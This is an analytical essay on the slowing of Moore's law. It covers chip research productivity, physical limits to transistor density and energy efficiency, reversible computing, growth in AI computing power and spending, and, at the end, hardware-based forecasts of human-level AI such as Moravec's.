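In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) concluded that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it, so if transistor counts grow at a constant rate while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, productivity falls by a factor of 18.

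Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers from spending. They added up the research budgets of Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Samsung and more than two dozen other chip and equipment companies, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, even if the companies spent some of it on machines. Dividing by wages, rather than adjusting for general inflation, keeps rising salaries from looking like extra research effort. To measure what the research produced, they assumed that transistor counts had doubled every two years since 1971. If the doubling has slowed, research productivity has fallen by more than they estimated.

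The factor of 18 depends on which spending counts. Intel pays people to design processors as well as to shrink transistors, and Samsung makes many things besides chips. By the paper's most cautious measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between 1971 and 2014. If salaries in the chip industry rose faster than those of graduates in general, the method would also count the extra pay as extra researchers. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number may not double the number of ideas. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues considered halving the growth rate of research effort, which they called an extreme adjustment. The 18-fold increase in effort would then be about fourfold, and productivity would still have fallen.

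Other critics object to measuring progress in percentages. The OECD describes a dispute over whether constant research effort should produce constant proportional growth. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first processor meant adding 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a chip with 50 billion means adding 50 billion. Judged by the number of transistors added, researchers have become far more productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that economists shouldn't assume exponential growth merely because it is easy to model. The blog Nintil still finds the chip example persuasive, because transistor count had held up best while other measures were already slowing.

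The objection about percentages is a good reason to doubt that ideas as such are getting harder to find. But it does little to support a forecast that Moore's law will continue, because the law is itself a claim about proportional growth. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace, which it can afford only if sales grow enough to pay for it.

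### Who pays for more expensive transistors

AI companies now provide much of that money. Hutcheson points out that high-performance computing, which is largely AI and data centres, brought in 57 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Google's AI models processed 9.7 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write, in April 2024. The monthly figure rose to 480 trillion a year later and 1,400 trillion by October 2025. Hutcheson accepts that shrinking transistors no longer cuts their cost, and argues that chipmakers now shrink them to make chips more valuable.

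Buyers put up with the extra cost because it adds little to the price of an AI chip. Bajarin puts gross margins on AI processors at around 75 percent, so manufacturing accounts for about a quarter of the price. If the total manufacturing cost rose by 25 percent and the seller passed on the increase dollar for dollar, the chip would cost about 6 percent more. A data centre operator would accept that for a chip that did 15 percent more work or used much less electricity.

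This reply answers the prediction that chipmakers will stop building new nodes because nobody can afford them, but not the claim about cost, which Hutcheson and Bajarin both accept. Bajarin thinks that without AI, the loss of cheaper transistors would have limited progress at the leading edge much more severely. The next few nodes therefore depend heavily on AI spending. Cheaper products gain less from them, and PhoneArena expects only the most expensive phones to use 2 nm chips at first.

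Buyers of AI systems also care more about how much work a whole system does than about what its transistors cost. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest Nvidia data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025 and found that peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format suited to AI, doubled about every 1.3 years. Much of this came from better design. Adding hardware for 16-bit numbers, and later special units for multiplying matrices, raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Some of the improvement came with higher launch prices, which rose by about 23 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, and higher power consumption, which rose from 171 to 1,100 watts.

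Such gains are good evidence that computers can keep getting faster as Moore's law slows, but they don't undermine Koomey's data on transistor counts or Hutcheson's argument about cost. Koomey uses the slowdown to argue for improving the rest of the computer, including its software. However, designers can make some improvements only once, and Hennessy considers the easy gains from specialised chips "largely harvested".

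The gains also depend on what the buyer wants to compute. Many scientific simulations need the extra precision of 64-bit arithmetic. On Nvidia's top chips, 64-bit speed doubled only about every two years, and has fallen since 2022 as the company has given more of each chip to AI.

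## How much room physics leaves

The roadmaps and cost estimates assume that smaller transistors will still work. Some physical effects already cause trouble at today's dimensions, but the limits set by the most basic physical laws are still far off. Both sides can therefore cite physics, because how much room is left depends on which limit they choose.

### Limits that engineers already face

Electrons can pass through a thin barrier even when they lack the energy to get over it. This effect, called tunnelling, lets current leak through a gate's insulating layer and, in a very short transistor, through a channel that should be off. Kumar (2015), in *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law*, gives the probability of tunnelling as exp(−2*a*√(2*mE*)/ħ), where *a* is the barrier's width, *E* its height, *m* the electron's mass and ħ the reduced Planck constant. For a barrier of 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, the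 probability is about 1 in 5 × 10¹⁵ at a width of 5 nm, 1 in 2 million at 2 nm and 1 in 1,400 at 1 nm.

Small transistors also differ from one another. Manufacturers tune silicon by adding foreign atoms, which land at random. The number in a channel typically varies by about 10 percent between transistors when the average is 100, and by about 30 percent when the average is 10. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) adds that a few missing atoms in the insulating layer can change how a transistor performs. Designers have to supply enough voltage for the worst transistors, which wastes energy in the others. Fins eased both leakage and variation for several generations.

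Wires get slower as they shrink, because a thinner wire has more resistance and electrons scatter off its rough edges. A taller or wider wire has less resistance but more capacitance, so raising its voltage takes more charge. The delay depends on resistance multiplied by capacitance, so a wire can't be both fast and compact. Chipmakers went from four layers of similar wires in 2000 to as many as 16, with thick wires for long distances. Even so, Markov reported that a signal could no longer cross a chip in one clock cycle, and that 50 to 80 percent of the logic gates in fast chips only boosted signals along the wires.

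Nearly all the energy a chip uses becomes heat, which has to leave through the chip's surface. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, draws 700 watts over 814 square millimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre. Kumar calculated the heat from switches at the quantum limit on size, which is about 1.5 nm for a switch that moves one electron with the least possible energy. Packed side by side and switching as fast as quantum mechanics allows, they would give off 3.7 million watts per square centimetre, about 600 times as much as the Sun's surface. A chip with switches that small would have to keep nearly all of them idle or run them far more slowly.

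### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Back to the Future* (Frank, 2018) explains why. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the present determines the past. Resetting a bit to 0 leaves the circuit in the same state whether the bit was 0 or 1. The information about its earlier value must therefore survive elsewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, as heat.

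No practical circuit can work at that minimum. If a switch holds its state behind an energy barrier of height *E*, thermal motion carries an electron over the barrier with a probability of about exp(−*E*/*kT*). At *E* = *kT* ln 2 this probability is one half, so the switch's state is random. A chip with 100 billion transistors running at 2 billion cycles per second, with one chance of error per transistor per cycle, would make about 850 errors a second with a barrier of 40*kT* and one in about 400 years with a barrier of 70*kT*. On these assumptions, reliable switching takes about a hundred times the Landauer minimum energy.

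Wires dissipate far more energy. Charging a wire of capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* and then discharging it turns *CV*² into heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the capacitance of wires on a chip at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, a figure that hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. They estimate that each transistor that switches has about 240 nm of wire to charge. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging that length dissipates about 8,000 times the Landauer minimum, and a wire one millimetre long dissipates about 34 million times as much as the minimum.

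Cooling the chip doesn't lower the minimum total energy, because the work of refrigeration cancels the saving. At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, the Landauer minimum is 71 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to pump each joule of heat back up to room temperature. TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* describes a September 2026 estimate by physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem that a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor could store a bit and erase it using about five times the Landauer minimum at 4.2 kelvin. With perfect refrigeration, the total would still be about five times the room-temperature minimum, and real refrigerators use much more energy. The physicists inferred the energy needed for erasure from simulations, and one of the paper's three reviewers opposed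 publication.

### The most efficient conventional processor

Ho and colleagues combined these costs to estimate how efficient conventional chips could ever become. They covered digital chips that erase bits as they work, and considered arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, about the shortest that are useful for training AI. In their model, the energy of one operation is

*E* = *Q* × *N* + *c* × *L* × *W* × *V*²

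The first term is the heat from each transistor switch, *Q*, multiplied by the number of switches, *N*. The second is the cost of charging *W* wires of average length *L* and capacitance per unit length *c* to a supply voltage *V*. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range for the best chip that engineers might eventually build:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Heat per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
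| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 to 2 picofarads |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The figure of 30 transistors comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch at a time. The upper figure allows for control circuits, which seem to increase the H100's transistor count about tenfold. Ho and colleagues left out leakage because fins had cut it so sharply that it added little to the total.

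Voltage is one of the most important uncertainties because the energy spent on wires is proportional to its square. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve that energy, and lowering it to 0.2 volts would cut it twelvefold. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but some test circuits used the least energy at around 0.2 volts because they leaked too much at lower voltages. Some engineers think a useful chip needs at least 0.5 volts.

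Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. The size of a simple multiplying circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so they counted one 16-bit operation as sixteen 4-bit ones. This put the limit for 16-bit numbers at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency of about 1.4 × 10¹². One standard deviation either way gives a range from about 40 to 1,000 times.

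The estimate is generous because the low end of its range for wire length covers only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules, while a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 530 operations. A chip could come close to the limit only if it reused each number many times.

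### The headroom in 2026

Nvidia's Rubin chip, scheduled for the second half of 2026, performs 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts its power use at roughly 1.8 kilowatts. Rubin therefore performs about 2.2 × 10¹² operations per joule, and the limit is about 130 times higher.

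The headroom looks larger for 4-bit numbers. Rubin performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second in training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. That is 1.9 × 10¹³ per joule, and the limit is about 240 times higher. The headroom is larger than for 16-bit numbers because Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is only about nine times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, not sixteen times. Cooling and networking also use power, so the headroom for a whole site is larger still. NVIDIA's figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips imply headroom of about 180 times for 16-bit numbers and 340 times for 4-bit ones.

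Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors over the fifteen years before 2023. At that rate, a 130-fold improvement would take 19 years and a 240-fold improvement 21, so conventional chips would reach the limit in the second half of the 2040s. The factor of five either way would move that date about six years earlier or later.

Efficiency at a fixed precision has recently risen more slowly. Rubin does only about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. At that pace, efficiency would double about every six years, and a 130-fold improvement would take more than 40 years. Moving from 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 to 4-bit arithmetic on Rubin would give almost 14 times as many operations per joule, but much of that gain comes from using shorter numbers. Designers can halve 4-bit numbers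 only twice before reaching a single bit.

### Limits that gave way

Markov warns against taking any such limit at face value. According to a standard formula in optics, lasers with a wavelength of 193 nm should not have been able to print details smaller than about 69 nm. Manufacturers used them for the 45 nm to 22 nm generations anyway, by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out right. Other limits are too remote to matter. Two calculations from constants such as the speed of light put the end of Moore's law 150 and 600 years away, while the industry's roadmap put it 10 to 20 years away.

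Markov also gives examples of the opposite mistake. The industry roadmap once projected that processors would reach 10 gigahertz at the 45 nm node, but they stayed between 3 and 4 gigahertz. Forecasters had counted on solutions that nobody had developed. Any way around a limit has to break one of the assumptions behind it, so it is important to examine those assumptions.

Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes optical connections, memory that does its own computing and engineered nanomaterials. imec's planned one-molecule-thick channels would arguably already fall outside it. New wiring could raise the ceiling considerably, because wires account for about half of the energy when every quantity is set to the middle of its range. Any technology that erases bits would still need at least the Landauer minimum of energy for each bit erased.

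Distance sets one limit that Markov considers reasonably tight. Signals travel at a finite speed, so adding processors eventually stops helping because they are too far apart. Even with unlimited processors, the time needed for a calculation of *n* steps grows at least as fast as the cube root of *n* on a flat chip and the fourth root in a solid block. Ignoring constant factors, a trillion-step calculation would take at least the time of 10,000 steps on the chip and 1,000 in the block. Stacking circuits can therefore make computers faster, but the full gain requires an unlimited number of layers.

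### Computing without erasing

Frank argues that only reversible computing can keep improving efficiency indefinitely. A reversible computer avoids erasing information, so Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to it. Landauer had considered the idea but thought it would only postpone the erasing, because the computer would eventually fill its memory with leftover results. His colleague Charles Bennett showed that the computer could work out an answer and then run the intermediate steps backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything.

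The circuit must also recover its electrical energy. An ordinary chip switches a wire abruptly between the supply voltage and ground, and loses the energy as heat. In an adiabatic circuit, the supply voltage rises and falls gradually, and a resonator recovers the charge for the next step. At half the clock speed, the voltage changes more slowly and each operation loses about half as much energy. The chip also does half as many operations per second, so its power falls to about a quarter. Two chips at half speed therefore do the same work as one at full speed with about half the power, as Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, explained to FirstPrinciples.

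This arrangement needs both reversible logic and gradual charging. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on designing such circuits automatically, points out that an adiabatic circuit that erases a bit loses the full *CV*², not just *kT* ln 2, because it has no path for returning the charge. Running steps backwards also requires extra wires and operations, which can offset part of the saving.

Frank says that nobody has found a physical law that sets a minimum energy loss per operation for reversible computers. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Earley showed in 2022 that they must still emit some heat, though much less than conventional computers. Frank cites a design for molecular rods and joints, which nobody can yet build, that would use about 74,000 times less energy per operation than the Landauer minimum. Superconducting circuits have gone below that minimum in the laboratory, but Markov doubts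 that they can be made large enough to be useful.

Frank also concedes that reversible circuits made from ordinary transistors are probably too slow to offer much overall benefit in the near term. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If reversible chips cost the same each, replacing one H100 with two half-speed chips would save $1,500 in electricity but add $30,000 in hardware. The Splitting Infinity blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* also predicts little benefit on Earth, where energy is a small part of the cost. A data centre that can't get a larger power connection might pay more for the saving. The calculation would also change if chips became much cheaper.

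### Reversible chips so far

Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. It used about 30 percent less energy than an ordinary chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank, who now works at Vaire, calls it the first chip to combine reversible logic with a resonator on one piece of silicon.

Vaire Computing's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures success by a recovery factor, the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy that becomes heat. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1. Vaire's Ice River chip reached 1.77 on a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 on a circuit that adds numbers, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*. At 1.41, the adder recovered 29 percent of the energy, which fits the saving Science News reports. Simulations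 had predicted a factor of 2. The chip ran at 500 megahertz, well below the speed of an ordinary processor, and was made with an old 22 nm process.

Vaire aims to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as conventional silicon, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. A factor of 1.41 shows that the principle works in an ordinary manufacturing process but is very far from that goal. The company says its second chip will focus on better logic. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* called its component promising but said that more demonstrations had to follow. A different approach looks better in theory. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a circuit that would recycle 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, a recovery factor of about 30.

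### How many decades, and of what

Physics leaves room for decades of improvement in density and energy efficiency, but only at well below the historical pace. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that imply a smallest workable transistor between 2.5 and 15 nm wide. Shrinking the gate pitch from today's 48 nm to a width in that range, and shortening cells in the same proportion, would make a single layer of transistors 10 to 370 times denser. The table compares this with the room left for efficiency. At the recent pace, density doubles every seven years, as on imec's roadmap, and efficiency doubles every 2.7 to six years.

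| Measure | Room left | Years at the recent pace | Years at a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of one layer, 15 nm transistors | 10 times | 23 | 7 |
| Density of one layer, 2.5 nm transistors | 370 times | 60 | 17 |
| 16-bit operations per joule | 130 times | 19 to 42 | 14 |
| 4-bit operations per joule | 240 times | 21 to 48 | 16 |

Doubling every two years would use up even the largest of these allowances in 17 years. Extra layers would put more transistors over a given area, but each active layer adds heat to the same surface. Four layers that each produced as much heat per square centimetre as an H100 would together give off almost 350 watts per square centimetre. Energy efficiency therefore limits how much work a densely stacked chip can do, however many transistors it has.

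Physics also limits price-performance. By Ho and colleagues' figures, electricity is about one-eleventh of the cost of owning an H100, so free chips of the same efficiency would make computing only 11 times cheaper. If those chips were also 207 times as energy-efficient, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper. Further reductions would require cheaper electricity or a technology outside their model, such as reversible computing.

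## Whether AI computing can grow while transistor progress slows

The computing power available to AI has grown far faster than transistor density. Many people conclude that a slowdown in transistors matters little to AI, because designers can speed up chips in other ways and companies can buy more chips. The past few years support this view. Whether it holds for the coming decades depends on how much of the growth came from steps that designers and buyers can repeat.

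### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, merged two databases into a list of 470 graphics processors that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It divided each processor's speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its price and fitted an exponential trend. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Earlier estimates for graphics processors had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. For 26 processors that researchers had used to train AI, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that this was partly because researchers had moved to better processors as their budgets grew.

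In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data on Nvidia data-centre processors from 2007 to 2025, speed per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic rose by 31 percent a year, doubling about every 2.5 years, almost exactly as Epoch AI had found. Speed alone grew faster across all 102 processors, doubling every 1.67 years in 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.43 years in 16-bit, but launch prices rose by about 15 percent a year. The per-dollar figures leave out about a third of the processors, whose prices the researchers couldn't find, and they don't adjust for inflation.

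A third series, also from Epoch AI, divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the total spending on them in constant dollars. It covers 24 chip models, and those that sold more count for more. The series measures computing power in bit-operations, the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score for both. On this measure, the computing power a dollar bought grew 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years.

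| Sample | Period | Measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 graphics processors (Epoch AI) | 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.46 years |
| Nvidia data-centre processors (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 2.5 years |
| The same processors | 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed per dollar | 2.0 years |
| The same processors | 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed, ignoring price | 1.43 years |
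| AI chips, weighted by spending (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per dollar | 1.7 years |

The spending-weighted figure is the most relevant to AI companies but the least reliable guide to the long run, because nearly all of the growth came in one jump. A dollar bought only about 6 percent more computing each year until mid-2024, then roughly twice as much each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 percent a year. The result also depends on how the newest chip, the B300, is rated. It is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while earlier chips would have been only twice as fast. This difference raises its score by more than half. If Epoch AI had rated the chip at 8 bits, the average for the last quarter of 2025 would have been about a fifth lower.

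Computing prices also depend on demand for chips. The price of renting Nvidia processors had risen by about 48 percent in recent months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026). Customers got less computing per dollar even though the chips were as good as before.

### Memory lags behind

A processor has to wait for numbers to arrive from memory before it can work on them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the capacity of Nvidia's memory doubled only every 3.29 years, and its bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second, only every 3.41 years. At those rates, a chip's 16-bit arithmetic would become about 127 times faster in ten years, while its memory bandwidth would grow less than eightfold. To keep the chip busy, a program would then have to do about 17 times as much arithmetic on each number it fetched.

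Much of the growth in memory bandwidth came from an expensive switch to high-bandwidth memory, which has a much wider connection to the processor. When Nvidia began using it in 2016, bandwidth immediately more than doubled. Bandwidth per dollar has grown by less than 8 percent a year, doubling about every nine years. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for data have therefore sped up much more slowly than the headline figures suggest.

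An AI agent is often such a program, because the model must keep rereading a long record of its earlier work. Yet the chips' capacity for this work has recently grown faster than their peak speed. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, it rose 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold. Li's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory. The technology site iXBT explains in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the index accounts for memory and the links between chips, and rates Nvidia's GB300 at eight times the older H200. In a test with a real model, the GB300 reached about half the calculated rate. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next chip, Vera Rubin, to bring only a 2.2-fold gain.

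### Where the gains came from

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed a much faster pace than any of these studies. In 2024 Huang presented a thousandfold gain over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second for 4-bit numbers, with an extra doubling that only some calculations can use. For the same reason, the comparison is a convenient list of the methods Nvidia used. Their figures allow a rough split:

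| Source of the gain | Factor | Can designers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 | At most twice more |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | Only for suitable data |
| Circuits for multiplying matrices | about 5 | Mostly a single gain |
| Two pieces of silicon in one processor | 2 | Yes, but each piece costs money and power |
| Everything else, including more transistors on each piece and faster clocks | about 13 | Depends largely on new nodes |

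The gain from using shorter numbers has the clearest limit. Even if AI models worked perfectly with single-bit numbers, computing would speed up by at most another factor of four, assuming that speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved.

A chip can skip zeros and leave out half the multiplications when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Some AI models still work with this many zeros after adjustment, but a calculation that needs all its values does not benefit.

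Matrix circuits suit AI because most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. An ordinary arithmetic unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Nvidia's first tensor core, introduced in 2017, multiplied two four-by-four matrices per cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and additions. The factor of five in the table compares Nvidia's best chip of that year with AMD's, which had no matrix circuits and was about a fifth as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. AMD added matrix circuits in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's.

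Larger matrix circuits need either more transistors or space that other circuits now occupy. Nvidia has little space left to take from its circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, in which AMD's best chip of 2025 was already 63 times as fast as Nvidia's.

Adding pieces of silicon is easier to repeat, but buyers pay for each one, so speed per dollar improves much less than speed per processor. Packaging is also a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the logic chips themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025.

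A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. More than five of them came from using shorter numbers, skipping zeros and adding matrix circuits, which designers can hardly repeat. The gains in the last row of the table supplied fewer than four doublings, or one about every 2.2 years, and those gains would shrink most if transistor density grew more slowly. The optimists are right that designers found large gains elsewhere, but those gains can't replace better transistors indefinitely.

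### Better software

Programmers can also make software run faster on existing chips by writing more efficient code. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer. A simple Python program took about seven hours. Rewriting it in C, a language closer to the machine's own instructions, made it 47 times faster. They then divided the work among the cores, arranged it so that the data stayed in fast memory, and used instructions that process several numbers at once. The final version took 0.41 seconds, more than 60,000 times faster than the first.

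The final program also ran at about 40 percent of the computer's theoretical peak, so better code could have made it at most 2.5 times faster. AI companies start much closer to that limit because their models already use carefully tuned routines for multiplying matrices, so they can't expect another 60,000-fold speedup from the same kind of work.

Leiserson and colleagues also looked at new algorithms and simpler, more specialised hardware. They expected the gains from all three sources to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Smaller transistors used to speed up almost every program without any effort from programmers, whereas a better algorithm helps only with the problem it solves. They thought improvements would come most easily where one organisation controls a large piece of software or hardware and can redesign all of it. The big AI companies fit that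 description, and a 10 percent saving is worth a great deal to a company with hundreds of thousands of chips. These companies also have better training methods that reduce the number of operations a model needs, which adds to any gain from running each operation faster.

### Better chips and more chips

Much of the growth in AI computing doesn't come from better chips. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the success of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

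If a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 / 1.5) for computing power to grow 2.5-fold. The 1.5 and 2.5 figures cover different periods, but sales data show nearly the same growth in spending. Epoch AI estimates that customers spent about $22 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 1.75-fold increase per year. Measured in doublings, spending growth accounted for more than half of the increase in computing power.

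The largest systems show a similar split. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, reports that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. The biggest now contain more than 100,000 chips and cost billions of dollars.

The AI industry was able to expand so quickly partly because other industries had already built what it needed. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Those factories could switch to AI chips with little delay. Once AI has taken most of the capacity that other products can spare, further growth has to wait for new factories.

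### Money and electricity

Spending can't grow by a factor of 1.7 a year for decades. Investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and the world economy produces roughly $120 trillion. At that growth rate, AI investment would reach a tenth of today's world output in about five years and all of it in nine. Spending on chips alone, which was $240 billion a year in late 2025, would take about three years longer to equal today's world output.

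Financing would probably limit growth much earlier. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and lenders will want evidence that AI can earn the money back. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, describes how recessions and a stock market crash interrupted the booms in railways, electrification and the internet. The railways and the internet kept growing afterwards, but a crash could set chip purchases back by several years.

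AI may make the economy grow faster, which would leave more to invest and could postpone the limit, but the spending required soon becomes implausible. If spending grew 1.7-fold a year for twenty years, it would reach about 40,000 times today's level, or more than 300 times the world's current annual output.

Electricity sets a similar limit. AI data centres used about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. The chips used 11.8 gigawatts, and cooling, networking and other equipment used the rest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that energy efficiency improves about 1.34-fold a year. If total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, power use would grow almost 1.9-fold a year (2.5 / 1.34). The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average, and at that rate AI would need all of it in under eight years.

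Flat spending would relieve most, but not all, of this pressure. A fixed budget would still buy about 1.5 times as much computing each year, but energy efficiency would rise only 1.34-fold, so each year's purchases would draw about 11 percent more power than the previous year's.

At some point, then, spending on chips has to slow to something like the growth of the economy. From then on, the computing power that AI companies can buy each year depends mainly on price-performance. The table shows how much difference that makes over ten years:

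| What continues | Growth per year | Growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rising spending and better chips, as since 2024 | 2.5 times | about 9,500 times |
| Price-performance at the 2023–2025 rate | 1.49 times | 54 times |
| Price-performance at the 2006–2021 rate | 1.33 times | 17 times |
| Transistor density on imec's roadmap | 1.10 times | 2.7 times |

Even the 17-fold increase would be substantial, and it would require no extra spending. But between 2006 and 2021, transistor density grew faster than imec now expects, and designers had not yet used up the gains from matrix circuits and shorter numbers. Without a new source of improvement, price-performance is likely to grow more slowly than it did then. For the next few years, the growth of AI computing depends more on AI companies' budgets and power supplies than on the pace of transistor progress. Over several decades, transistor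 progress matters more, because budgets and power supplies can't keep outgrowing the economy.

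## Whether hardware trends can date human-level machines

If computing power grows at a steady rate, and a machine needs a certain amount of it to match a person, it should be possible to work out when such machines will arrive. Forecasters have made this argument since the 1970s. It runs as follows:

1. A machine needs a certain amount of computing to do what a human brain does.
2. The brain itself gives a usable estimate of that amount.
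3. The computing power that AI developers can afford grows at a known rate.
4. Human-level machines will therefore arrive at about the time developers can afford enough.

The conclusion also requires software to keep up with hardware. In 1976, McCarthy doubted that it would, and later forecasters differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals edges or movement in a small patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second (100 × 1,000,000 × 10). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina,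 so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked this estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of an ordinary computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because no independent evidence supports that fraction.

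Moravec argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only when the hardware for one cost about $1,000. Computer performance had doubled every two years after the Second World War and seemed to be doubling every year by the late 1990s, so he expected home computers to match the brain before 2030. He attributed AI's slow progress until then to researchers buying cheaper computers instead of faster ones. A typical AI program in 1990 still ran at about a million instructions per second, the same as in 1960.

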